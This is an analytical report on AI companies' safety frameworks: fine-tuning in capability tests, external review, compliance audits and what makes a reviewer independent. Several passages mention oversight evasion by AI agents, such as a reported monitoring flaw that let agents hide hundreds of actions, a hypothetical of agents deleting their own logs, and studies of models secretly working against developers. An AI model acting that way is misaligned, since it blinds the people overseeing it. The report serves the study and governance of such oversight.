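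METR didn't get a clear account of what would count as High. OpenAI first described the decision as holistic and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal them or the reasons for them. The study shows that the fine-tuned model was about as capable as o3 or less so, and OpenAI placed o3 below High. But readers can't tell how far below the threshold either model was, which they would need to know to judge whether a derivative version might cross it.

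The study is good evidence that a well-funded fine-tuning attempt can fail to push a model over a threshold, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general. The developer studied its own model and published the results in August 2025. The model had already had so much reinforcement learning that the researchers expected only targeted gains. A model with less reinforcement learning might have improved more, and so might a later model that starts closer to the threshold.

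### Between testing every version and testing none

A developer that tested every version as thoroughly as gpt-oss would go bankrupt or stop offering fine-tuning. If a thousand customers each fine-tuned a model and each test cost a million dollars, the bill would be a billion dollars. Most of those versions would be for tasks like sorting insurance claims. The experts who write and grade biology tests are also scarce, and testing an insurance model would leave them less time for the next flagship.

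A commenter on Adler's post, who signed as Daniel, had worked on early tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022. He recalled warning colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. They agreed that it would come in time, but nearly three years later he was sad to find that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

Testing a model without fine-tuning is useful when the model crosses a threshold, because it is then plainly dangerous, so "worse than useless" goes too far. But a pass can mislead, since a score of 76 without fine-tuning looks reassuring and may mean only that nobody has tried very hard to raise it.

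A developer can allow for better elicitation by adding a margin, called a safety buffer, to each score. OpenAI concedes in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that any single attempt at elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a company needs an upper bound, which a conservative buffer would supply, and says that OpenAI doesn't mention a buffer. The post also argues that a buffer would be better than squeezing every test in before a release, because OpenAI has rushed its tests in the past to avoid a delay.

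A study like the one on gpt-oss could show how large the buffer should be. The developer would fine-tune one model from each generation as hard as it could and record how much the score rose. If the score rose by seven points and the threshold was 80, the developer would treat any related model that scored 73 or more as having crossed the threshold. The model in the example, at 76, would get its safeguards before anyone began work on a laboratory assistant. Each later version would need only a quick automated test, and experts would step in when a score came within the buffer.

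This approach works only against attackers no stronger than the one the testers imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model extensively for its own research and then releases the weights for others to build on. OpenAI's study didn't cover that case, and the start-up might have more data and money than the imagined attacker. The measured gain would also go out of date as methods improved, so the developer would have to repeat the test periodically, on the kind of schedule that Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave up.

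In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a rule that would take almost no extra work. He argues that because OpenAI tests a model for a particular kind of access, it should state the conditions along with the rating, for example that the model is below a threshold as long as nobody can fine-tune it and certain safeguards stay on. If a condition changed, OpenAI would have to test again. Version 2 has a similar clause on deployment changes, but it doesn't require OpenAI to publish the conditions. If it did, the pharmaceutical company in the example could see before it started that the rating didn't cover its plans.

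## Promises to consult outside experts on models and safeguards

METR's advice made OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss a harder test. A developer working alone has less reason to look for its own weaknesses. Safety frameworks contain several promises to involve outsiders, but OpenAI has weakened its promise since 2023, and xAI has replaced its own with a weaker one. Anthropic now promises a more thorough review than it used to, but only under conditions that it says no model has met. In 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders more access than their frameworks required.

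### Four kinds of external review

A company that promises "external review" may mean any of four things, ranging from a phone call with a professor to months of access to its source code.

The simplest form of consultation is to ask for an expert's opinion. A developer might show a virologist its plan for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. She might notice that the plan ignores the hardest step, which the company wouldn't discover from its tests because they all leave that step out. But she sees only what the company shows her, and she can't check its results.

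In red-teaming, outsiders attack the safeguards by trying to persuade a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, or by trying to get past the system that monitors it. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a failed one proves much less, since the attackers may have run out of time. Red-teamers also learn little about how much harm the model could do without its safeguards.

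Outside experts can test a model's capabilities, preferably with the safeguards switched off. They may find that the company underestimated the model because it used poor prompts or skipped fine-tuning. These tests don't show whether the safeguards work.

In the most ambitious kind of review, outsiders judge the company's whole argument that the risk is acceptable, which takes more than testing its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which outside testers could check. Another is that its safeguards would probably deal with certain kinds of catastrophic harm, which red-teamers could check by attacking them. But Anthropic also claims that it has considered the right threats, which nobody can establish by testing a model.

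Someone also has to decide whether the eight claims together support the conclusion. A reviewer who reads the whole argument can do that, but may have to trust the individual test results. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which doesn't really count as an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

### OpenAI's promise of access

In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". OpenAI said this was meant to deepen red-teaming and capability testing.

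OpenAI didn't say how much access it would give, to whom, or how long before a release. The promise was still useful because it covered releases whether or not the company thought a model was dangerous. Because OpenAI promised to "continue" giving access, outsiders could also compare each release with earlier ones. But the company made the promise subject to its usual decision process, in which the chair of its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. OpenAI's leaders could probably have refused access in a particular case.

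In section 5.2 of version 2, OpenAI replaced this sentence with three clauses, each with its own conditions.

| Kind of review | Conditions | What OpenAI then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of capabilities | OpenAI judges that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and outside evaluation is "available and feasible" | It "will work with" outsiders to evaluate the model independently |
| Attacks on safeguards | OpenAI judges that the deployment warrants them, and high-quality outside testing is available | It "will work with" outsiders to evaluate the safeguards |
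| Expert opinion | The Safety Advisory Group chooses to ask for one | Any opinion becomes part of the evidence the group considers |

The first two clauses contain the word "will", but OpenAI decides whether the main condition holds, so they bind the company little more than "may" would. If a model stays below the warning levels in OpenAI's automated tests, the advisory group can close the matter without consulting outsiders. OpenAI is therefore most likely to bring them in when it already suspects that a model is dangerous, even though an outside evaluator might overturn a reassuring result from weak tests.

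OpenAI's promise also depends on evaluators being available, and good evaluators are often busy. OpenAI doesn't promise to book them in advance or to wait for them. If it asked for a review a week before a release and nobody was free, it would have kept its promise.

OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outsiders to test a model's safeguards by attacking them, in particular when the model is above the High threshold. It could therefore judge by itself that the safeguards are good enough and release a model that it believes would help a novice make a known biological weapon.

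Version 2 of OpenAI's framework no longer promises government access and mentions governments mainly as advisers. OpenAI takes feedback from the US government, where appropriate, on which risks to track, and it would consult American officials about a model that gave serious help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Officials could contribute their knowledge this way, but they could not test the model. The US institute lost little in practice because it already had its own agreement with OpenAI, but institutes in other countries could no longer cite the framework when asking for access.

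In the beta, OpenAI listed audits, external access and safety drills as its three accountability measures. In the change log for version 2, it explains why it is giving the drills a lower priority but doesn't mention audits or external access.

The new text improves on the old sentence by separating tests of safeguards from tests of capabilities and by adding expert opinion, which the old sentence didn't cover. Overall it is still clearly weaker, as Zhu also concluded. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to tell a researcher who asks why she has no access to a new model that the model didn't warrant it, which it couldn't do under the 2023 text.

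### xAI and the companies with less to lose

In its February 2025 draft safety framework, xAI promised external red-teaming of its safeguards. The closest equivalent in the August version is a statement that xAI "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of what it publishes.

The new sentence is weaker and offers something different. A red-teamer who receives an unredacted model card can read xAI's own results, including the parts withheld from the public, but can't use the card to find a vulnerability that xAI missed. xAI is also free to publish nothing, and then there would be nothing to share. The European terms in the June 2026 version don't show whether xAI has restored its promise.

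Google DeepMind has moved slightly in the other direction. In 2024 it planned to explore how to involve independent third parties in assessing and reducing risks. By version 3.0 of its framework, it said it may use external evaluators if it needs another opinion on how close a model is to a critical level. This is a sensible time to ask, since a company's own testers are most likely to disagree about borderline models. But saying it may use external evaluators is only a small step beyond the 2024 plan.

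Meta and Microsoft left the use of outside experts largely to their own judgment in their first frameworks, so their 2026 versions had no firm promise of outside review to remove. The general language about collaboration in Microsoft's February 2026 version doesn't give any outsider the right to test a model.

### Anthropic's change from expert input to external review

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to solicit input from external experts while developing and carrying out its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. The promise was firmly worded, but a single conversation with one expert would have satisfied it.

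The experts had less influence over decisions. Anthropic said it "may" ask for outside input before reaching a final conclusion about a model. In high-stakes cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would "likely" ask for it before deciding. Otherwise, outside comments on the finished reports would help Anthropic improve its methods for the next model.

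Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this promise with two others. One is that Anthropic will "usually" seek feedback from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise before executives approve a Risk Report. The word "usually" makes this weaker than the old promise, but the timing is better. Executives now receive any outside feedback together with the report, so an expert who spots a mistake could influence their decision, not just the next round of tests.

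The other successor, in section 3.6, is a full external review of the Risk Report. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, identify key claims they disagree with, and suggest how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any redacted passage is relevant to their disagreements, so that readers of the review can tell whether they have seen the disputed evidence.

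Reviewers receive the Risk Report almost unredacted. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so it can't cut a passage merely for being sensitive. It also expects to spend some time answering the reviewers' questions, but it doesn't promise them access to the model or the raw test data. Reviewers can therefore find flaws in the report's reasoning but could easily miss a bad result that Anthropic left out.

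The reviewers also see the report late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and make their decisions before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then has a week to send it to the reviewers, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By the time they reported a serious error, customers might already have been using the model for a month. Anthropic says it will try to work towards completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

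The review in section 3.6 is much more demanding than asking for expert input. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Its weakness is that Anthropic rarely has to use it.

### When Anthropic must commission a review

Version 3.0 requires a review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it will "work toward" the practice.

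A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Requiring less outside review when the whole argument is public is reasonable, because anyone can then criticise it, but nobody has to read a public report or answer a list of questions about it within 30 days.

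The condition about capability is much harder to meet. In version 3.0, Anthropic reserved the label "highly capable" for models that could take over everything that big, elite research teams do, or speed those teams up enormously, in areas like energy, weapons development or AI. For now, Anthropic would assess only AI research, by asking whether the model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

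This was essentially the higher of the two thresholds for AI research in version 2.2. Anthropic estimated there that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' progress in one year would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth. The lower threshold, the ability to automate a junior researcher's work, doesn't trigger a review under version 3.0.

No model qualified for external review when version 3.0 took effect because Anthropic had set a threshold that it didn't believe any of its models had reached. The promise was easy to adopt because it required no immediate work. Anthropic described external review as an experiment, and it might have learned more by also requiring reviews of less capable models.

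Suppose Anthropic built a model that could help a team of experts design a new pathogen. It would have good reason to redact most of the biology section, which would leave the public unable to judge it. But Anthropic wouldn't automatically need an outside review of the redacted pages, because the model wouldn't count as highly capable unless it could also transform AI research.

Anthropic has since revised the definition. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, for reasons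 that plausibly include automated research.

According to the changelog, a model wouldn't cross the threshold if AI were only making up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, but stayed at its usual rate with them. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic still wouldn't have to commission a review. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That makes sense for deciding when to apply the strongest safeguards, but less sense for external review, because a second opinion would be valuable in estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

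No model appears to have met the condition since. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, an Arabic news report on an amended filing for Anthropic's share offering, says the company hasn't classed any current model as past the threshold. Anthropic's internal estimates suggest it may reach the threshold soon.

In the same filing, Anthropic admits that it noticed an earlier acceleration in its own development only afterward, and that this could happen again. A mandatory review might therefore start well after the event it is supposed to examine. If a model crossed the threshold the day after one Risk Report, the next report might be six months away, and the reviewers' comments might come a month later.

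Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review even if neither condition holds. This is an improvement, but the Trust can ask for the review to be private, in which case the public might learn nothing from it. Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. This is a practical way to use specialists, since few people understand both pathogens and deceptive models. However, if nobody outside the company reads the whole report, no outsider can judge its overall argument. Anthropic could avoid this by giving one reviewer the full text and letting specialists advise on the difficult parts.

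The change strengthens the promise for the rare model that meets both conditions and weakens it for the rest. Under version 2.2, outside experts had some part in every full assessment. Under version 3.4, an ordinary Claude model "usually" gets outside feedback, and it gets a full review if Anthropic or the Trust wants one.

### The outside reviews of 2026

Anthropic has obtained outside review without the automatic trigger. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Later in the year, Anthropic also arranged for METR to have nearly the same access as its own risk assessors.

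OpenAI changed its practice more visibly. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, it said in September 2026 that outside assessors could examine its safety cases, test important safeguards, measure capabilities in the main risk categories, and investigate serious incidents in which a model misbehaved. The incident investigations were an addition, since section 5.2 covers models and safeguards but not incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix any problems before the assessors published them.

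In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations can see source code, training data and unfinished models where their work requires it.

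Section 5.2 does not require OpenAI to go this far. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI could let the arrangement lapse after this first phase without changing its Preparedness Framework.

### Scarce reviewers, release schedules and security

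Anthropic said it made external review an experiment because there were no well-established organisations or procedures for it. OpenAI makes a similar point indirectly by promising outside tests only if they are available.

Developers can do something about the shortage of outside evaluators. OpenAI found four organisations for its first phase. Anthropic has contacted Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face about evaluations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But METR is working with both companies, which suggests that the most experienced evaluators already have little spare capacity.

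Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. If five developers each commissioned four reviews of that size a year, they would need the equivalent of about 40 people working full-time. That is a lot for a small field, but Anthropic alone promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of its employees. Evaluators would also find it easier to hire if developers promised them regular work, because a clause that applies only when reviewers are available gives little reason to train more of them.

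Release schedules are a better reason for caution. OpenAI releases models frequently, and it counts outside evaluations among the "resource-intensive" parts of its deep dives. The reviews it described in September could take weeks or months. Requiring one for every small update would keep customers waiting for improvements that pose no new danger, including fixes to safeguards.

But many useful reviews don't have to delay a release. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI uses the system for many models, so one review can be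 valuable for all of them. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports also avoid delaying releases, because they don't follow the release calendar.

Capability tests are harder to separate from a release, since each new model may be able to do something its predecessor couldn't. A developer could give evaluators a few days before release to test for the most dangerous capabilities and let them finish testing afterwards. It would have to be willing to restrict the model if they then found something serious.

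AI companies worry that outside evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. An evaluator who works at several companies could easily do so, even by accident. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the building. Researchers could still leak what they remember, but these precautions make it difficult to take model weights or source code.

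Keeping outsiders away also creates a security risk. In three weeks, two visitors found vulnerabilities that OpenAI's staff had evidently missed and that an agent might have found later. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it uses, though the visitors hadn't checked the fixes.

A company might also argue that it no longer needs outsiders because its own testers are better. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounties combined at getting past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The bounties pay members of the public to find ways around its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the goal in October, nearly three months early. It had compared a largely automated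 system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards that ran from April to September.

If the comparison is fair, this is good news, because an automated attacker can test every new version of a safeguard without waiting for volunteers. But Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and could make it only because outsiders had supplied the earlier results. Anthropic still lists bug bounties among its planned protections. If it dropped them, it would have no equally good way to learn of attacks that people had found and its own system had missed.

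## Promises to have compliance with the framework audited

The outside reviewers of 2026 mostly examined models and the systems that monitor them. A company can do well on both while ignoring parts of its own framework, and it takes a compliance audit to find that out. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it retained its promise to commission such an audit about once a year, but it doesn't promise to publish the result. OpenAI promised in 2023 to have its evaluation results independently audited and dropped that promise in 2025. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that included a different kind of audit pledge.

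### Following the framework and being safe

A compliance audit can't show that a model is safe. A company could run every biology test its framework requires, on time, and release a model that passes them all but is still dangerous, because none of the tests covers the step that attackers find hardest. An auditor would clear that company, but would fault another that released a harmless model without the sign-off its framework requires.

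Auditing is still useful despite this limitation, which financial audits share. Investors want a clean audit even though it means only that a company's accounts are fair, not that its shares are worth buying. People outside an AI company use its framework to predict what it will do with its next model, and they can't do that if they don't know whether it followed the framework with the last one.

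### What an auditor needs

An auditor can find a breach only if the framework's commitments are specific enough to break. Anthropic's policy has had both precise and vague rules on when to evaluate its models. The 2023 version required evaluations every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The 2024 version set the interval at six months but said that Anthropic would "routinely" run a preliminary assessment to check whether that interval had passed.

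Suppose Anthropic finished a full round of tests on 1 January. Under the 2023 rule, the next round was due by 1 April, and an auditor could tell from two dates whether the company was late. Under the 2024 rule, staff who check every two months might check in mid-June, find that six months haven't passed, and check again in mid-August. The full tests would then start seven and a half months after the last ones. If staff checked only twice a year, the gap could approach a year. An auditor would struggle to call either delay a breach, because the policy doesn't define "routinely".

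The seven-and-a-half-month example comes from the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the 2024 revision. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already meant at least every six months. The post's author agreed that this was surely the intention, but mainly objected that such wording makes it harder to say what Anthropic has clearly committed to. An auditor has to establish this too.

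Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer wherever the text was unintentionally ambiguous, and the officer is still responsible for interpreting the policy. An auditor who accepts the company's reading of every unclear clause will find few breaches.

An auditor also needs records, such as dated test results and signed decisions. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasons, so an auditor would have records to review. Staff interviews are important too, because employees may know about a shortcut that nobody wrote down.

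Finally, the auditor must report to someone who can act on the findings and who didn't make the decisions under audit. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for plans to audit its security, including independent tests, but the findings were to go to management. This arrangement may well have improved security, but it gave outsiders no information.

### OpenAI's promise to audit its results

In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its Scorecard evaluations and the corresponding safeguards. The auditors would make sure that OpenAI reported its results accurately, either by reproducing the findings or by checking that the methods were sound.

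The auditors would have checked OpenAI's results but not its decisions, so this wasn't quite a compliance audit. If OpenAI had accurately rated a model High after safeguards and released it anyway, it would have broken its own deployment rule and still passed the audit. But auditors who reviewed the methods would almost certainly have noticed whether OpenAI was testing fine-tuned versions of its models, as the beta framework required. Steven Adler later had to look for signs of this testing in public documents and found little.

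OpenAI said audits "will" happen but let its Safety Advisory Group decide how often, with extra ones if the company's leaders or board asked. It set no minimum, although the same list recommended at least one safety drill a year. It promised to show any audit records to the board and, with redactions, to its staff. It didn't promise to tell the public that an audit had taken place, so the clause gave outsiders no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

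The audit promise is better described as removed than softened. Section 5.2 of version 2 has two clauses on outside evaluation and expert opinion, but neither requires anyone to check that OpenAI reported its own results accurately. Like an audit, they could expose a wrong result or a weak method, so a lenient reader could see them as a softer form of the promise.

OpenAI opens the same part of version 2 by saying that the public, governments and its industry peers should be able to trust in its "adherence to this policy", but the checks on adherence itself are internal. The Safety Advisory Group oversees adherence, though OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group. Any employee can report a possible violation, which OpenAI promises to track and investigate.

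### Anthropic's annual review

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer would assess "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic expected to revise the list of commitments because nobody had done such a review for a policy of this kind before. The clause probably dates from version 2.0, because it doesn't appear in the changelog entries for 2.1 or 2.2.

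Anthropic makes nearly the same promise in version 3.4. The entries for 3.1 to 3.4 list no change to it, so it was presumably in 3.0 too. Anthropic therefore kept the audit promise in the rewrite that removed the promise to notify the US government, which was directly above it in version 2.2.

If the promise dates from October 2024, Anthropic should have commissioned about two reviews by the end of 2026. The page where Anthropic logs developments under its policy lists no reviews between October 2024 and May 2026. That is weak evidence that none took place, because Anthropic never promised to publish or announce the reviews. It also didn't say who would receive the findings.

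Anthropic's framework has only two sentences on the compliance review but is much more specific about outsiders who review its Risk Reports. It sets out what experience they need and which conflicts of interest rule them out, and it asks them to publish their conclusions. Anthropic could extend the publication rule to the compliance review by adding one sentence.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework contains many requirements that an auditor could check. Anthropic must keep to its schedule for Risk Reports and share them with enough employees. The reports must describe its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version. It must also update the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance. An auditor could check most of these points in a few days using dates and lists of recipients. Other promises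 are too vague to audit, such as the one to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

The 2026 rewrite would have been a good case for an auditor to examine. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. For version 3.0, Anthropic gave little more than a link to a summary of the changes. It published marked-up copies of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its list of versions has none for 3.0, the version for which readers most needed one. An auditor would have had to decide whether a summary records "any differences" and could reasonably have decided that it doesn't, though Anthropic could argue that the link was enough.

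### Anthropic's account of its own lapses

Readers mostly have to rely on companies' own reports of their compliance. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four cases in which it had not met the letter of the policy's requirements.

Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it didn't design its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in effective compute. It concluded that all four issues posed minimal risk.

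The list is a point in favour of self-reporting. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the three-day delay, and a company that wanted to look perfect would have left it out. Publishing the list also let people challenge it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed that the missing techniques had made little difference, because Anthropic had said in an earlier report that it had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. The Anthropic employee then answered more precisely that the tests had significantly understated the model's abilities, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown it crossing one.

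Self-reporting can't reveal a lapse that the company didn't notice or chose to leave out, so readers had to take Anthropic's word that the list was complete. Anthropic also judged how serious its own lapses were, and had an incentive to find them minor.

The replaced tasks show how hard that judgment can be. The 2023 policy set a threshold at a success rate above 50% on "the tasks". One passage seemed to refer to a fixed list, while another suggested that the list only gave examples of the kind of task that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic called this an ambiguity. The forum post's author at first said that the text was not ambiguous and Anthropic's description was wrong, but withdrew the criticism after another commenter worked through the text. An independent auditor would have had to interpret the same passages, but could have published an interpretation that didn't come from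 Anthropic.

Anthropic also decided when to disclose the breaches and how to change the rules. It published the list on the day version 2.0 took effect, when the rules it had breached stopped applying. The new version doubled the testing interval, removed the ambiguity about the tasks and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. These changes may all have been sensible, but a company that finds its own breaches and then rewrites the rules can make its record look better without changing what it does.

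In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep reporting in this way. It would "periodically release information" on internal reports of possible noncompliance and on other difficulties in carrying out the policy. Its log of policy developments contains no comparable list of lapses after October 2024, though Anthropic may have discussed some elsewhere. Version 3.4 has no such general promise, only a statement that Anthropic "may" give public notice of a serious breach. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what it had described. This preserves a useful part of the old promise, but the reports wouldn't have to include a missed quarterly update to the board.

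Meanwhile, Anthropic strengthened its internal channel for reporting noncompliance. Employees used to send reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can now choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Rules posted publicly since March 2026 also let them ask informally whether something might be a violation. These changes make it more likely that someone inside Anthropic will hear about a breach, but people outside have less assurance of hearing about it than they had under version 2.2.

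### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord is voluntary and one page long, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

The signatories agreed to four layers of controls. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord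 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

An auditor could, for example, pick 50 alerts at random from OpenAI's monitoring of Astra and check the times in the log against the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. That would test whether the safeguard works in practice, which Anthropic's procedural review doesn't do.

The accord doesn't cover compliance with a company's safety framework, however. A company that promised to notify a government institute within 72 hours but took a month could still pass the audit, because a notice to a government isn't obviously a control, a monitor or a detection system.

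The words "as intended" also let the company set the standard. If it intends its controls to catch only half of all dangerous requests and they catch half, they are operating as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The quoted text of the pledge sets no deadline or frequency. It has the auditor report to the board committee, and a company could keep the pledge without telling the public who its auditor is.

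| Text | What the outsider checks | How often | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta | Whether it reports evaluation results accurately | The Safety Advisory Group decides; more on request | Board and, with redactions, staff |
| OpenAI, version 2, section 5.2 | No audit of results; optional opinions on the evidence | – | Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic, 2.2 and 3.4 | Whether it followed its main procedural commitments | About once a year | Unspecified |
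| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Unspecified | Committee of the board |

The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could fill some of the gaps. They also accept that writing the measures into law may make sense. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027 and could also recommend legislation.

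None of the four outside assessors with which OpenAI made agreements in November has the task of checking whether the company follows its Preparedness Framework. The agreements arguably still count towards the pledge, since "evaluator" is a broad word and METR will study the company's monitoring.

Google, Meta and xAI made an audit pledge of some kind in the accord, whether or not their frameworks contain one. Microsoft and Amazon weren't among the six. METR's count of frameworks with accountability measures includes internal oversight, so it doesn't show how many other developers have promised a compliance audit.

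### Precise rules and box-ticking

Audits give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a developer promises tests every three months, an auditor can find a breach when a test is three days late, but would struggle to find one if the developer had only promised to test "routinely". One lesson Anthropic drew from its lapses was that its policies needed more flexibility.

Anthropic's reasons for lengthening the interval deserve some weight. The company found that the three-month rule led its teams to test often instead of testing well, and it said that the extra three days had produced better evaluations. An auditor who insisted on the deadline would have improved compliance but made the tests worse. Auditors can instead report that the company was three days late, give its explanation, and let readers decide whether the delay matters. Most readers would accept a three-day delay but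 might object to a much longer one, such as three months.

A harder problem is that frameworks increasingly call for arguments instead of specific measures. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe. An auditor can confirm that someone wrote the argument and that the right people approved it, but not that it is strong. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* identified this shift in 2024. It accepted that the exact safeguards were hard to specify in advance, but said this made checks on procedure much more important, and suggested strong third-party auditing. Such an audit would need to include the expert judgment of an external review. Anthropic seems to agree in principle, since version 3.4 says that independent auditors might review such arguments across the industry until governments do.

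The usual objections to outside scrutiny apply only weakly to a purely procedural audit. Checking dates and signatures doesn't take scarce expertise in pathogens or deceptive models, so an ordinary audit firm could do much of it. The auditor wouldn't need model weights or dangerous test questions, and the work wouldn't delay a release. The published result could be a single page listing the commitments the auditor checked and those the company missed, which is not much shorter than Anthropic's list of October 2024.

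## What makes an outside reviewer independent

An audit or an expert review of models and safeguards is worth little if the company can keep the result to itself or replace a reviewer it finds too strict. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators in September 2026 and had made arrangements with several by mid-November. Anthropic gave METR broad access and gave up its veto over what METR publishes. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower tasks, one of which lasts only six weeks. Neither company has written these arrangements into its safety framework, so either could end them without revising its framework.

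### Five conditions

A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, who controls publication, and whether the developer can end the arrangement.

A hypothetical reviewer meets all but one of the conditions for independence. The reviewer examines the system that monitors a company's AI agents and finds that the agents can delete their own logs.

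Reviewers who are free to publish can inform the public even when the company controls other parts of the review. The company may have chosen them in the hope that they would be lenient, but they can still publish any flaw they find. If the company paid them, readers can allow for that, as they do with financial auditors, whose clients pay them. Reviewers denied access to the logs would probably miss a flaw recorded there, but they could warn readers that no outsider had checked the logs. A company that can end the arrangement might never invite them back after they publish a flaw, but the public would still know about it.

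Control over publication matters most to people outside the company. The company can use a secret review to fix a flaw, but if it controls publication, the public may never hear about the flaw or learn that a review took place. A veto also makes favourable reviews less informative. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three critical ones, readers see seven favourable reviews, just as they would if it had commissioned only seven and all had been favourable.

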